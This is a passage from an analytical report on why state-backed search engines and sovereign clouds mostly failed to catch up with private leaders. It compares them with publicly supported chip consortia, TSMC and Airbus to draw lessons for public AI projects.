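China and Russia both launched state-backed search engines for the public. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, launched Jike in 2010 and appointed Deng Yaping, an Olympic table-tennis champion with a Cambridge doctorate in economics, to run it. Xinhua, the state news agency, followed with Panguso in 2011. Jike began shutting down its core search services in November 2013. By January 2014, the two engines together had less than 0.4 per cent of the Chinese market, while the private company Baidu had 58.33 per cent (Zhang, 2014, *State-backed search engines reportedly merge*).

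Quartz had earlier put Jike's share of searches below 0.0001 per cent. That is hard to believe of a site that ranked 376th in China for traffic a few months later, so the 0.4 per cent ceiling, though still very low, is the safer figure.

In March 2014 the two engines merged into ChinaSo. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Will China's new national search engine, ChinaSo, fare better* (2015), Min Jiang and Kristen Okamoto, who had studied Jike, blamed its failure on inferior technology, poor management, money trouble and indifferent users. ChinaSo ranked somewhat higher than Jike, at 225th in China in February 2015, while Baidu ranked first. Some users found ChinaSo better than commercial engines for the small but real purpose of looking up official policies and statements.

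Political control probably explains only part of the low numbers. It must have put some people off. A search for the New York Times on ChinaSo returned encyclopedia entries, stock prices and approved news about the paper, but not the paper's website. However, Baidu also had to censor its results, and hundreds of millions of people used it.

Russia's Sputnik came from the state telecoms company Rostelecom. An opposition member of parliament traced the idea to the 2008 war with Georgia, when officials disliked the top search results. Rostelecom planned to win market share by making Sputnik the default in state companies and government departments, according to The Moscow Times' *State-Run Search Engine to Launch in Spring*. The state employed about a quarter of the working population, so a default that stuck should have raised Sputnik's share well above 1 per cent. It never rose that far, so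 either the departments did not switch or their staff went back to the search engines they knew.

In 2014 Sputnik took in 136.6 million roubles and lost 150.5 million, so its income covered less than half its costs. In April 2016 it referred only about 100,000 users to other sites, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Search Engine Sputnik Could Close Amid Massive Losses*. The company already had state contracts to analyse user data for government websites and was considering making data analysis its main business. Sputnik dropped its search function in 2020.

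### Users, data and ranking

Money and timing are the usual explanations for these failures. In *Aid Package For Theseus Web 3.0 Project May Need Boost*, Gain pointed out that Theseus's grant was a fraction of what leading internet companies spent on research, and quoted an analyst who thought reinventing the internet would take billions of dollars a year. Critics of Quaero expected it to be a generation behind when it launched.

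The Chinese market gives reason to doubt that state-backed search engines failed because they had too little money or started too late. At the exchange rates of the time, the approved aid for Quaero and Theseus came to about $319 million, almost exactly what the anonymous source said Jike had spent. If that source was right, Jike spent about as much on one engine in one language as the two European programmes' aid combined, and still attracted almost no users. The private security company Qihoo 360 began offering search in 2012, after both state engines, and its share rose from 10.53 per cent in January 2013 to 24.85 per cent a year later. An analyst quoted by Zhang attributed this partly to the many people who already used Qihoo's anti-virus software and browser.

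Qihoo started with users, which helped because a search engine improves with use. If someone searches for "jaguar repair", clicks on the first result, comes back after three seconds and then spends ten minutes on the fourth, the engine records it. If many people do the same, the engine moves the fourth result up. Better results bring more users, who leave more records. They also bring advertisers, whose payments cover more crawling, more engineers and deals with the makers of phones and browsers. A new engine lacks these records, so it has to attract its first users with worse results.

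The feedback loop matters most for unusual questions. Suppose, for illustration, that an engine must receive a query 400 times to learn reliably which of two pages answers it better.

| How often the whole country types the query | Time for an engine with 90% of searches | Time for an engine with 0.4% of searches |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times a day | Under half a day | 100 days |
| Once a day | About 15 months | Over 270 years |

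The small engine can eventually learn from its own users how to answer the common query, but it will never learn the rare one that way. Real engines can also learn from similar queries and from the text of the pages, so the actual gap is narrower. Rare queries matter because people who get a bad answer to one tend to try another engine and may stay there.

A dispute over these records provides the best evidence that rivals need them. EU law obliges Google to offer other search engines some of its search data, and Google began selling a dataset in March 2024. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, explains why few companies bought it. To protect privacy, Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This removed more than 90% of distinct queries, including almost every rare one.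 The data were also about four and a half months old on average when buyers received them.

In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to share much more search data. *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (European Commission, 2026) calls the data "crucial for the development and optimisation" of other engines and says that only Google can collect them at scale. The Commission is defending its own order, and it did not measure how much the data would improve a small engine. But Google collects these data to optimise its own search, so it evidently finds them useful.

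A lack of user data cannot explain the failures of Quaero and Theseus, which never reached the stage where such data could have mattered because Thomson's planned customers were businesses. The feedback loop between users and data better explains the failures of Jike, Panguso and Sputnik, which had working sites and a state to promote them. Even there, we cannot separate the lack of data from bad management, since an engine that few people like also collects little data.

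### How Yandex and Baidu held off Google

Yandex in Russia and Baidu in China did keep Google out of first place at home, so they are a test of this explanation. Both were private companies that had many users before Google made a serious effort in their languages. Yandex opened its search engine in 1997, a year before Google was founded, and in 2016 it had 54 per cent of the Russian market against Google's 40.8 per cent. Yandex had years of Russian queries to learn from, while Sputnik had to start from nothing against two engines that already worked.

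Baidu is a less clear-cut case because it was protected from Google, which closed its censored Chinese search site in 2010 and later had its services blocked by the authorities. Baidu was already ahead by then, so protection does not explain how it gained its lead, but it probably explains part of how it kept it. The same protection did not help Jike and Panguso, which still had to compete with Baidu, because keeping out a foreign leader helps whichever domestic firm already has the users.

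The feedback loop between usage and search quality does not guarantee an incumbent's lead, either. Google reached two-fifths of the Russian market against an established local engine, and Qihoo took a quarter of the Chinese market in under two years. Both brought users from their other products. Japan's mainframe makers had found users through the rental company JECC, but the ministries that funded search engines mostly paid for technology and hoped that users would follow.

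A language model depends less on data from its users than a search engine does. Developers train the base model on text collected elsewhere, and they can also train it on a stronger model's outputs, whereas Google's rivals could not copy its click records. Users' conversations and corrections probably matter more in post-training, so a publicly funded model with few users would be at a disadvantage there. Sputnik's history is therefore better evidence about whether people will adopt a government's chatbot than about whether a government can train one.

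### OpenWebSearch.EU and Staan

European search projects now have smaller aims. OpenWebSearch.EU, a consortium of 14 universities, computing centres and other organisations in seven countries, set out in September 2022 to build an index that others could use for their own search engines. The EU gave it €8.5 million, or about €600,000 per partner over three and a half years. The project ended on 28 February 2026.

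The project crawled about 39 billion web addresses in 185 languages for that money, according to OpenWebSearch.EU's *OpenWebSearch ON AIR!*. Researchers can download the index, and the EU's LUMI AI Factory offers it to its users. The index is more than Quaero or Theseus left behind for web search, and it took about a twelfth of Quaero's subsidy. Cheaper computing and open-source tools are part of the reason.

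Companies cannot yet use OpenWebSearch.EU's index commercially because the project has not settled copyright and licensing questions. The project's *42 months in the making* says the index cannot compete with Google's or Microsoft's at its present size, and that direct competition was never the goal. The team was still preparing its first search interface when the grant ended. Most partners have continued as an informal initiative and are seeking long-term funding from the EU's next budget. They cite a study that projects a net benefit of €4.5 billion over ten years, but the project commissioned that study.

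Staan is a commercial venture owned jointly by two search engines, the French Qwant and the German Ecosia, through a company called European Search Perspective (EUSP). Both had relied on American suppliers for results. Staan began serving results in France in August 2025, and Ecosia's *EUSP search results are now live in Germany* announced the extension to German users. Staan also sells results to other companies, including AI developers whose systems need to look things up. Demand may grow, because Microsoft closed its equivalent service in 2025 and Google will close one on 1 January 2027, according to ten Houten's *European search API staan fills gap left by Google and Microsoft* (2026).

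In early 2026 the venture wrote to all 27 EU heads of government to offer each a national index. Its head, Wolfgang Oels, put the cost of a European search engine at around €50 million, about half of Quaero's subsidy. He had a product to sell, so the real cost may be higher. Governments could pay directly or, as The Brussels Times' *Europe's Google?* explains, get the index free if they made Ecosia or Qwant the default across their administration. The second option would bring the venture users, which the earlier projects lacked.

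Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google Search just lost a key market to a rival* that the European Parliament made Qwant the default search engine on its computers from 4 June 2026, though staff can change it. Sputnik's owner had hoped for the same kind of help on a far larger scale. Staan has a better chance than Sputnik had of keeping users gained this way, because it supplies results to search engines that people had already chosen for their privacy rules or, with Ecosia, its tree planting.

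Staan's index is still far from complete, and ten Houten considers the lack of user data one of its biggest gaps. The Commission's order could partly fill that gap by requiring Google to share anonymised search and click records from January 2027, at a price based on the cost of sharing them. Google asked the EU's General Court in September 2026 to annul the order and suspend it in the meantime, citing the privacy of European users. The deadline stands unless the court grants the suspension.

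## Case histories of sovereign clouds

A cloud provider rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet, so customers pay for what they use instead of buying and running their own machines. Large providers have lower unit costs because they buy equipment in bulk and spread the cost of buildings, software and engineers over more customers. They also save money by keeping their servers busier, which they can do because customers' demand peaks at different times.

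Ministries buy a lot of computing, so a government that wants a national cloud can supply some of the users that the state search engines never found. Governments usually want legal control as much as a lower price. Under the American Cloud Act of 2018, a US judge in a criminal investigation can order an American provider to hand over data it stores in Europe. A sovereign cloud is supposed to keep sensitive data out of reach of such laws. It doesn't have to match Amazon, Microsoft or Google, but it has to be good enough that customers choose it.

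### Andromède

France began as a shareholder, putting €150 million of public money into Andromède, a project it launched in 2011 to build a national cloud that would keep data on French soil. The technology groups that the government had called on could not agree, so they divided the money, according to *A page is turning for the French sovereign cloud*, a press article republished by the internet exchange operator France-IX. Orange and Thales founded Cloudwatt in 2012, SFR and Bull founded Numergy, and each pair added €150 million of its own.

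Cloudwatt's shareholdings suggest that it received half the public allocation. Before Orange bought out its partners in March 2015, it held 44.4 per cent of the company, Thales 22.2 per cent and the state 33.3 per cent, according to the Direction générale des Entreprises' *L’Etat annonce l’acquisition par Orange de sa participation dans Cloudwatt* (2015). If Orange and Thales paid €150 million for their two-thirds, the state paid €75 million for its third.

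Cloudwatt's sales target was modest for a company with €225 million of planned capital. Its head, Didier Renard, said in Silicon.fr's *Livrer 10 000 VM sur notre offre Cloud à la fin 2014* (2014) that he aimed to deliver 10,000 virtual machines, which are slices of a physical server that behave like separate computers, by the end of that year. The cheapest machine cost €0.035 an hour with Linux and €0.133 with Windows. Ten thousand of these running day and night would have brought in about €3 million a year with Linux, or nearly €12 million with Windows. Revenue could have been higher, since larger machines cost more. Renard also cited a rule of thumb that the price of a virtual machine halves every three years, which means a provider has to double its volume in that time to keep its revenue level.

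Running two rival ventures also duplicated software, data centres and sales staff for a small customer base. *Pourquoi il faut fusionner d’urgence Cloudwatt et Numergy* (Leroy Fleuriot, 2014) urged an immediate merger, but the ventures stayed apart. A merger probably would not have been enough. In 2013 the CIA awarded Amazon a cloud contract worth $600 million, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanies a proposed cloud law. That is about as much as the French state and its four industrial partners planned to invest in Cloudwatt and Numergy together, but Amazon's money came from a customer that needed a working service.

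According to the article that France-IX republished, neither venture could find customers. This is a slight exaggeration, because Tchap, the French state's messaging service, ran on Cloudwatt for a time. But the state did much more for the ventures as a shareholder than as a customer. In 2020, three years after it had left both ventures, the whole French public sector's recorded cloud orders came to only €1 million. The true figure was probably higher, because the government's accounts don't identify all such spending. Even so, Andromède had nothing like Japan's rental company JECC, which was useful to Fujitsu and NEC because it got their machines into customers' offices.

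In December 2015 the telecoms group that owned SFR bought the 33 per cent of Numergy held by Caisse des Dépôts, a state financial institution, and the 20 per cent held by Atos, according to Bryan, Garnier & Co's *Numericable-SFR completed the acquisition of stakes in Numergy* (2015). *Les enjeux de souveraineté des systèmes d’information civils de l’État* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, states that the government settled the last of its interests in January 2017 with a loss of €38 million. The court judged that the two companies had never reached their technological or financial goals. The loss is about a quarter of the €150 million, but the state was still paying into Numergy in 2015 and may never have invested the full amount. Orange closed Cloudwatt in early 2020.

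### Nubo and Pi

France's next clouds were owned entirely by the state. The interior ministry's Pi became fully operational in 2017, and the finance ministry's tax directorate opened Nubo in 2018. Both run in government data centres, hold sensitive data and are open to other ministries. At the end of 2024, each had around 13,000 virtual machines and a technical team of about 40 people.

Official figures for the cost conflict. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 4* (2026) records magistrates from the audit court telling a parliamentary inquiry under oath in March 2026 that the two clouds together had cost about €55 million over nine years. The magistrates' written report puts the cost of Nubo alone at €55.8 million between 2016 and 2024, and that of Pi at a comparable level. The written figure is more detailed, so the total was probably nearer €110 million. Either sum is small compared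 with the roughly €350 million that OVHcloud, the largest French provider, invested in its infrastructure in 2024 alone.

Nubo's accounts show how much scale matters. The state still charges ministries the tariff it set in 2017. The Cour des comptes reports that, at this tariff, the bill for 12,000 virtual machines would be 1.75 times what they cost to run, and the bill for 60,000 would be 5.4 times. If the price per machine is the same in both cases, running five times as many machines costs only about 1.6 times as much, so the cost per machine falls by two-thirds. This is an estimate for a size Nubo has never reached, but the cost per machine would clearly fall with scale.

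To get those savings, the state needs other ministries to move to these clouds, and few have. Other ministries account for about 5 per cent of Nubo's use, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026). For Pi, the state's digital directorate also puts their share at 5 per cent, while the interior ministry says it is 15 per cent.

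The audit court blames Nubo's tariff for putting ministries off, but price can only be part of the reason. In 2025 the tax directorate found Nubo cheaper than the French commercial clouds that meet the state's highest security standard, even though Nubo was charging users about twice its own costs. A ministry that already owns a data centre may compare Nubo with that instead.

Quality of service put off others. Nubo and Pi supply basic computing, storage and networks, but lack most of the ready-made databases and management tools that hyperscalers sell, so a ministry that moves in has to build those itself. Nubo guaranteed at least 98 per cent availability at each of its two sites, which allows each site about a week of downtime a year. When the agency responsible for France's electronic invoicing portal considered Nubo in 2022, it found that the cloud could not provide the capacity and availability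 the portal needed. At the time of the audit, Nubo and Pi had barely begun to offer the recent graphics chips that AI models run on.

Ministries also dislike depending on each other. Agriculture, education and ecology all kept developing their own platforms, although the digital directorate warned that no single ministry could build a cloud alone. But the education ministry's platform, Cloé, cost €10 million between 2017 and 2024 and ran 4,400 virtual machines. That is less per machine than Nubo, though slightly more per unit of memory. The two platforms do different jobs, and their accounts may not cover the same things. Still, a ministry that builds its own platform isn't obviously wasting its own money, even if it raises the cost for everyone else.

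The tax directorate has not moved most of its own work to Nubo either. It hosts about a quarter of its systems there and was aiming for 30 per cent by 2027. Some older programs are not worth moving, and some run only on special hardware.

Nubo has had some success. It hosts four times as many projects as it did in 2020 and charges less than its secure competitors, but sharing it hasn't worked. Tchap, which moved from Cloudwatt to Pi, has done better. It grew from fewer than 190,000 active users in 2024 to more than 420,000 in 2026, after the prime minister told the administration in July 2025 to adopt it. Messaging has an advantage because each new user makes it more useful to the others, and installing it doesn't require rewriting existing systems such as payroll.

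By July 2026 Nubo and Pi had each grown to nearly 20,000 virtual machines. Officials were working to make them compatible, but the tariff had not changed, according to the Assemblée nationale's inquiry.

### Gaia-X and SecNumCloud

A government can also set standards for cloud services and leave others to run them. Germany proposed Gaia-X in 2019, France joined, and an association to run it followed in 2020. The project aimed to link Europe's many small providers through common specifications. A hospital, for example, could then store its records with one company, analyse them on another's computers, and replace either company without starting again. Together, European providers might match Amazon's range of services, which none could match alone.

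Francesco Bonfiglio, the association's former chief executive, told the AI Now Institute, an American research group, that members had joined with incompatible goals. Some wanted a European hyperscaler, others wanted a lobby for restrictions on American companies, and others wanted a body that could set compulsory standards. Microsoft and Amazon were also members. The members fought bitterly, and the association produced no European alternative to the hyperscalers.

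Bonfiglio rejects the obvious explanation, that letting the American companies in was the mistake. He says that competition rules left no choice and that excluding rivals is no way to beat them. In his view the damage came later, when lobbies inside and outside the association weakened its requirements and drew it away from building anything. The two explanations overlap, since a company that would lose business under a strict requirement has an incentive to use its membership to argue against it. Bonfiglio also has his own record to defend, and he puts much of the blame on politicians and lobbyists.

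Gaia-X fell short of the goal Bonfiglio describes, a "trusted, federated and hyper-distributed cloud infrastructure" that would give European providers a competitive advantage. Its defenders sometimes reply that it was never meant to be a cloud, which is true in the sense that it was not going to own data centres. The association could publish specifications, but nobody had to follow them, and the European Commission, which supported it, did not make them compulsory. If he were starting again, Bonfiglio would set up a think tank to define the standard and a separate company to sell services based on it.

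Even a successful federation would have gained only some of the benefits of scale. Common specifications make it easier for customers to combine providers, but each provider still buys its own servers and pays its own engineers. The savings in Nubo's figures come from running more machines with one team and one set of software.

France's security standard for clouds, SecNumCloud, is much stricter than anything Gaia-X achieved. To qualify, a provider must meet about 360 requirements and have its head office in the European Union. A single non-European shareholder may own at most 24 per cent of the provider, and all non-European shareholders together at most 39 per cent. Since 2021 the government has required either SecNumCloud or a state cloud for sensitive data, though in 2023 it narrowed what counts as sensitive.

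The standard had some effect. Recorded public orders for cloud services, qualified or not, rose from €1 million in 2020 to €52 million in 2024. French providers took 63 per cent of the business over the period, far more than their share of the national market. But €52 million is less than 2 per cent of what the state spends on computing each year. In July 2025 only nine companies offered qualified services. Qualified services cost 25 to 40 per cent more than the same provider's ordinary ones.

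Some ministries decided that a sovereign cloud cost too much. In 2022 the education ministry, which has 1.2 million staff, ran a tender for personnel software that called for SecNumCloud or an equivalent. It then chose a non-qualifying bid built on software from the American company Salesforce, against the advice of both the cybersecurity agency and the data protection authority. The only other bid exceeded the maximum price. The ministry also had reason to want a system that worked, because it had abandoned its custom-built one in 2018 after spending €400 million on a project budgeted at €60 million. The first part of the American system was running in every school region within 16 months.

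Other buyers may get a compromise in which French companies control the service but the technology is American. Thales has set up one such venture with Google, and Orange and Capgemini have set up another with Microsoft. Both keep their data in separate French data centres. Orange and Thales had founded Cloudwatt to build a French alternative, and ten years later they were selling access to American technology. Like Singapore's adapted language models, these services depend on outside developers for further improvements.

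### Growth without catching up

European cloud companies more than tripled their revenue in Europe between 2017 and 2024, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). The European market grew sixfold over the same period, so their share of it fell from 29 to 15 per cent. All amounts in the table except the 2024 total are calculated from Synergy's shares and growth rates.

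| Cloud revenue in Europe | 2017 | 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole market | about €10 billion | €61 billion | 6 times |
| European providers | about €3 billion (29%) | about €9 billion (15%) | 3 times |
| All other providers | about €7 billion (71%) | about €52 billion (85%) | 7 times |

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 70 per cent of the market, while the largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2 per cent each. Bonfiglio reports that the European share fell from 26 to 10 per cent between 2017 and 2020, a steeper fall than Synergy gives. Synergy's figures are probably more reliable, because the firm's business is measuring this market and the European Commission also describes a near-halving over roughly the same years.

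Much of the growth came from customers who were new to the cloud. The share of EU companies buying cloud services rose from 18 per cent in 2014 to 53 per cent in 2025. Almost any competent provider could grow in such a market, so rising revenue is weak evidence that a policy has helped a provider catch up. Similarly, a public AI project that reports tripling its computing power in a few years has given little evidence that it is catching up with frontier firms.

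European providers' share of the market has been stable since 2022. Synergy expected the market to grow by 24 per cent in 2025. If that rate lasted, European providers would have to grow by 24 per cent a year just to stay at 15 per cent, and by about 38 per cent a year to get back to 29 per cent in six years. That growth would also require investment. American providers invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, and OVHcloud's €350 million for 2024 is less than 1 per cent of what they spend there in a year. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, calls this an "impossible hill to climb" for anyone hoping to challenge the leaders. He thinks most European providers have settled for local customers with particular needs, sometimes as partners of the American companies.

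A provider with a small market share can still be good at what it does. Bonfiglio argues that most organisations don't need the almost unlimited capacity of a hyperscaler, and he may well be right about a town council's records. But demand is shifting towards services that need large-scale capacity. Synergy found that cloud services for generative AI were growing by 140 to 160 per cent a year, and these services depend on large numbers of expensive chips.

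### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act to strengthen Europe's position. According to the Commission, American providers captured most of the growth between 2017 and 2021 because they had built at large scale before demand took off. The US government helped as an early customer, with contracts like the CIA's. European providers were mostly national or regional companies, each too small to compete. They responded by specialising in customers with strict privacy needs or by partnering with the hyperscalers, and some telecoms companies in effect became resellers.

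The European Commission identifies two gaps in EU law. On the supply side, Europe has no framework for strategic investment in computing beyond its publicly supported AI computing centres. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, and the act would give data centre projects access to faster environmental assessments. On the demand side, Europe has rules on cloud switching and security, but nothing that encourages customers to choose European services, and its procurement law does not deal with sovereignty. In December 2025, member state governments asked for the act to include common criteria for what counts as a sovereign cloud. Agreeing on these criteria will be hard. The EU's cybersecurity agency has been working on a cloud certification scheme since 2019 without a final result, and France failed to get protection from foreign laws included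 in it.

Public purchasing matters more than faster permits for helping European providers catch up. Faster permits help whoever has the money to build, currently mainly the hyperscalers. The Assemblée nationale's inquiry expects hyperscalers to be the main beneficiaries of the data centres now planned in France. Europe could triple its capacity without European providers gaining any market share. Common purchasing criteria could steer public money towards European providers, as SecNumCloud did in France on a small scale, but only if ministries cannot opt out as easily as the education ministry did.

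The Commission sent the proposal to the Council, which represents the member states' governments, on the day it was published. The proposal can become law only if the Council and the European Parliament agree on a text, which usually takes well over a year for a regulation like this.

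## Publicly backed projects that caught up, and how much the money mattered

Like Japan's mainframe makers, several other publicly backed followers caught up. American chip makers won back the lead they had lost to Japan, Taiwan built the company that now makes most of the world's advanced chips, and Airbus came to deliver more airliners than Boeing. Governments helped pay for all of this, but their money may not have been the cause. A company strong enough to win a subsidy might have done well without one, and an industry can recover because the exchange rate moved.

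To estimate how much public money mattered, economists compare subsidised firms with similar firms that got no help, and check whether the gap between the two groups changes once the money arrives. Research consortia suit this method because they have membership lists and start dates.

### SEMATECH

Fourteen American chip makers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed the SEMATECH consortium in 1987, after Japanese firms had taken much of their market. The Defense Department paid almost half of SEMATECH's annual budget of about $200 million. Each member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and lent engineers to a shared site in Austin, Texas. The staff there tested new manufacturing equipment and told the members what worked, but SEMATECH sold no chips itself.

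The American industry recovered over the next few years, and many people gave SEMATECH some of the credit. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, were more cautious because the dollar had fallen sharply at about the same time, a trade agreement had restrained Japanese competition, and memory chips, where Japan was strong, were losing importance to microprocessors. So they asked the narrower question of whether joining SEMATECH changed how much a company spent on research.

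The answer depends on why firms joined. If they wanted to commit themselves to research that rivals can easily copy, which no firm would pay for alone, their total spending should rise, by at most the 1 per cent of sales they paid in. If they wanted to share work that each had been doing separately, their spending should fall. For example, if 14 firms each spend $10 million testing the same machine, one joint test would save them $130 million in total with no loss of knowledge. Irwin and Klenow call these the "commitment" and "sharing" hypotheses, and argue that only commitment gives a reason for a subsidy, since firms gain from sharing costs without one.

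| Research spending as a share of sales | Before 1988 | From 1988 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH members | 10.5% | 11.4% | +0.9 points |
| Other US chip firms | 7.4% | 11.3% | +3.9 points |

Members' research spending rose by much less than other firms', but this comparison is crude because new companies kept joining the second group and may have spent more on research than the ones they replaced. Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each of 71 firms with its own record between 1970 and 1993, adjusting for the firm's age, its research spending the year before and industry-wide swings in each year. Membership was associated with a drop of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in research spending as a share of sales. On the members' 1991 sales, that comes to about $300 million a year, three times the federal subsidy. The subsidy seems to have lowered the cost of research rather than increased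 the amount.

The estimate covers only six of SEMATECH's 14 members because it excludes firms like IBM and Hewlett-Packard, which did not make most of their money from chips. It also measures members' spending only relative to that of outsiders, so if outsiders spent more to keep up with SEMATECH, the increase would appear as a cut by the members. The estimated effects on investment and productivity were too uncertain to be very informative.

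In *SEMATECH Revisited*, written for a National Academies volume, Flamm and Wang (2003) reanalyzed the same data and could not reproduce many of the published results. Two sets of figures had been swapped, and a reported drop of 1.04 points came out as 0.01 when they recalculated it. Twelve of the 71 firms classed as chip firms neither made nor designed chips. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years of data, but the estimates still varied considerably depending on which firms and years they included. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH had reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

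They also disputed the inference that the subsidy was unjustified because members spent less. A new product might need three preliminary projects that are too expensive for any one company. If two companies split the cost, the product may become worth developing for both, so sharing would increase research. This would happen if joint work complements in-house research, whereas Irwin and Klenow model the two as substitutes. Nobody has good evidence on which is closer to the truth.

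Flamm and Wang's strongest evidence comes from what happened after federal funding ended in 1996. The members kept paying, and paid more than before, so SEMATECH must have been worth its fees to most of them. This also makes it hard to claim that the research still depended on the subsidy by then, although the 14 rivals may have needed the subsidy to start cooperating.

SEMATECH's members had led the world a few years earlier, and they still had factories, engineers and customers. A similar AI consortium would need several firms near the frontier that are duplicating each other's work, and few countries outside the United States and China have even one.

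### Japan's chip consortium and its successors

SEMATECH partly imitated a Japanese project. From 1976 to 1980 Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba worked together on very large-scale integration (VLSI), or packing far more components onto a chip, so that Japan could match IBM's next generation of computers. METI, whose predecessor sponsored the work, puts the project's cost at about ¥73 billion, of which the state paid ¥29 billion. Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28 per cent in 1975 to 52 per cent in 1988.

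METI also estimates that subsidies never exceeded 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the five companies' sales, but those sales included everything from televisions to power equipment. In *VLSI Revisited*, Sigurdson (2004) compares the project's research funds with chip sales alone and gets 3 to 4 per cent in the early years. That is a lot, given that the average American chip firm in Irwin and Klenow's sample spent 8 per cent of its sales on research before 1988.

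Sigurdson thinks the project gave the industry a tremendous boost, but he also reports a dissenting view from inside the companies that only the equipment makers benefited, and that the chip firms took part because nobody turns down money. Some of the details fit this view. Between a quarter and a third of the budget went on American machines. The researchers expected to need electron beams to draw finer circuits, but ordinary optical methods kept improving. Nikon, which had supplied the project, brought out a wafer stepper (a machine that projects circuit patterns onto silicon) in 1980. Canon followed, and together they broke the American company GCA's hold on about 90 per cent of that market.

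Sigurdson gives other reasons for Japan's success, mainly quality control and the companies' willingness, until the early 1990s, to pay for chip plants out of profits from their other businesses. Much of the patient capital therefore came from the firms rather than the ministry.

Europe's version of the consortium did not catch up. Chip makers, equipment firms and research institutes launched the Joint European Submicron Silicon Initiative (JESSI) in 1989. It cost about $2.4 billion. Public money covered half, about $1.2 billion over eight years, which was more than the roughly $800 million that Washington gave SEMATECH over a similar period. Europe's share of the world chip market still fell in the first half of the 1990s. The programme did produce a high-precision wafer stepper, and by 2004 the Dutch company ASML was a strong contender in that market, so Europe's share of the chip market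 may understate what it got for its money. Even so, Japan, America and Europe took much the same approach and got very different results, which suggests that much depended on the companies taking part.

After the VLSI project ended, Japan ran enough consortia for statistical analysis. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara studied about 145 government-sponsored consortia that started between 1980 and 1992. With help from the Japanese Patent Office, they matched each consortium's goals to categories of patents. They then counted the patents that each member, and comparable firms that had not joined, took out in those categories before, during and after the project.

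Branstetter and Sakakibara's simpler comparison implies that members took out about 60 per cent more patents than other firms in the year a consortium began. A consortium can hardly have had that effect within months. More likely, firms already moving into a field chose to join. When Branstetter and Sakakibara compared each firm's patenting in a field with its own record in the same field, using only inventions the firm thought worth patenting in the United States as well, the gain shrank to about 5 per cent.

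Consortia made larger gains when their members worked on similar technologies, since they had more to learn from each other. Gains were also larger when the research was basic and not close to a finished product, although that result relies on managers' own ratings of a smaller set of projects. Consortia whose members sold competing products tended to do worse, as one would expect if a firm's rivals get the same advantage it does, but this effect faded in the strictest tests. Budget size made little difference. Branstetter and Sakakibara take this to mean that design matters more than money, but they had to assume that each budget was split evenly across firms and years, and such rough measurement can hide a real effect.

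Members also seem to have held back useful discoveries. Patenting levelled off as the consortia were ending and then jumped. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms were waiting until they could claim the discoveries for themselves, because before 1990 the consortium usually owned patents from joint work.

Other estimates are in the same range. Sakakibara and Branstetter (2002), in *Measuring the Impact of ATP-Funded Research Consortia*, found that firms produced nearly 8 per cent more patents a year for each additional American consortium they joined. They did the study for the agency that funded the consortia, but their data end in 1995 and so probably miss some of the benefits. ITIF's *Japanese Firms Increased Their Productivity in Robot Technology R&D* (2019) cites a study of Japanese robot research that found a gain of 13 per cent.

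An earlier paper, *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997), found that frequent members also spent more on research, the opposite of the SEMATECH result. The kind of work may explain the difference. About 80 per cent of SEMATECH's research money went to projects meant to give usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. Companies would have done much of that work anyway, so sharing it saved them money. Basic research is more likely to lead to projects they would not otherwise have started.

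Gains of 5 to 13 per cent are useful but small compared with the gap between public AI efforts and frontier firms. A team with a tenth of a frontier firm's research output would reach a little over 11 per cent of that output after a 13 per cent improvement. The conditions that favour such gains are also hard to arrange, because the firms that know most about training large models sell nearly identical assistants to the same customers, and much of the work of building a frontier model is applied engineering. A consortium is probably better suited to research on training methods or testing than to building a joint flagship model.

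### TSMC

Taiwan started much further behind than Japan. Its state-backed Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), founded in 1973, licensed an ageing chip process from the American company RCA in 1976 and sent engineers to the United States to learn it. In 1987 a new firm, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), took over a pilot plant that ITRI had built, along with many of its staff. The government put up just under half the capital and the Dutch group Philips more than a quarter. Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments before he came to run ITRI, became TSMC's head.

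Public money was probably decisive for TSMC. Intel and Texas Instruments declined to invest, and ministers had to press Taiwanese businessmen to contribute. But the business idea mattered at least as much. TSMC made chips only for other companies and sold none of its own, so a small design firm could hand over its plans without helping a competitor. Such firms multiplied in the following years, and TSMC grew with them. It did not have to beat Intel at the start because Intel did not offer this service.

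TSMC also needed time, about 30 years, to reach the front of the industry. It could catch up that slowly because each generation of chips was a smaller version of the last, which made the target as predictable as IBM compatibility had been. Followers in AI also know the general recipe, but a state that was as patient with a model builder would have to pay for dozens of successive models, each out of date soon after release. It could more easily copy TSMC's choice to offer a neglected service, for example by training models to order for hospitals or ministries that no frontier firm wants to serve individually.

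### Airbus

People who want Europe to build its own technology giants often point to Airbus. In an opinion article, *Europe's great tech mirage*, Monck (2025) credits governments that saw aviation as strategic, put in capital and waited while European airlines supplied orders. That is broadly right. France and Germany agreed to build the first Airbus in 1969, and it entered service with Air France, then a state airline, in 1974. Sales were poor for several years, and Airbus did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003.

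Governments funded Airbus through launch aid, which consisted of loans for developing a new aircraft that the company repaid from sales. If the aircraft sold poorly, taxpayers bore much of the loss. The United States complained to the World Trade Organization, and in 2010 a panel found that without the aid, Airbus could not have launched its airliners as designed and when it did. This is unusually good evidence of what would have happened without the aid, because both sides had hired lawyers and economists to argue that question.

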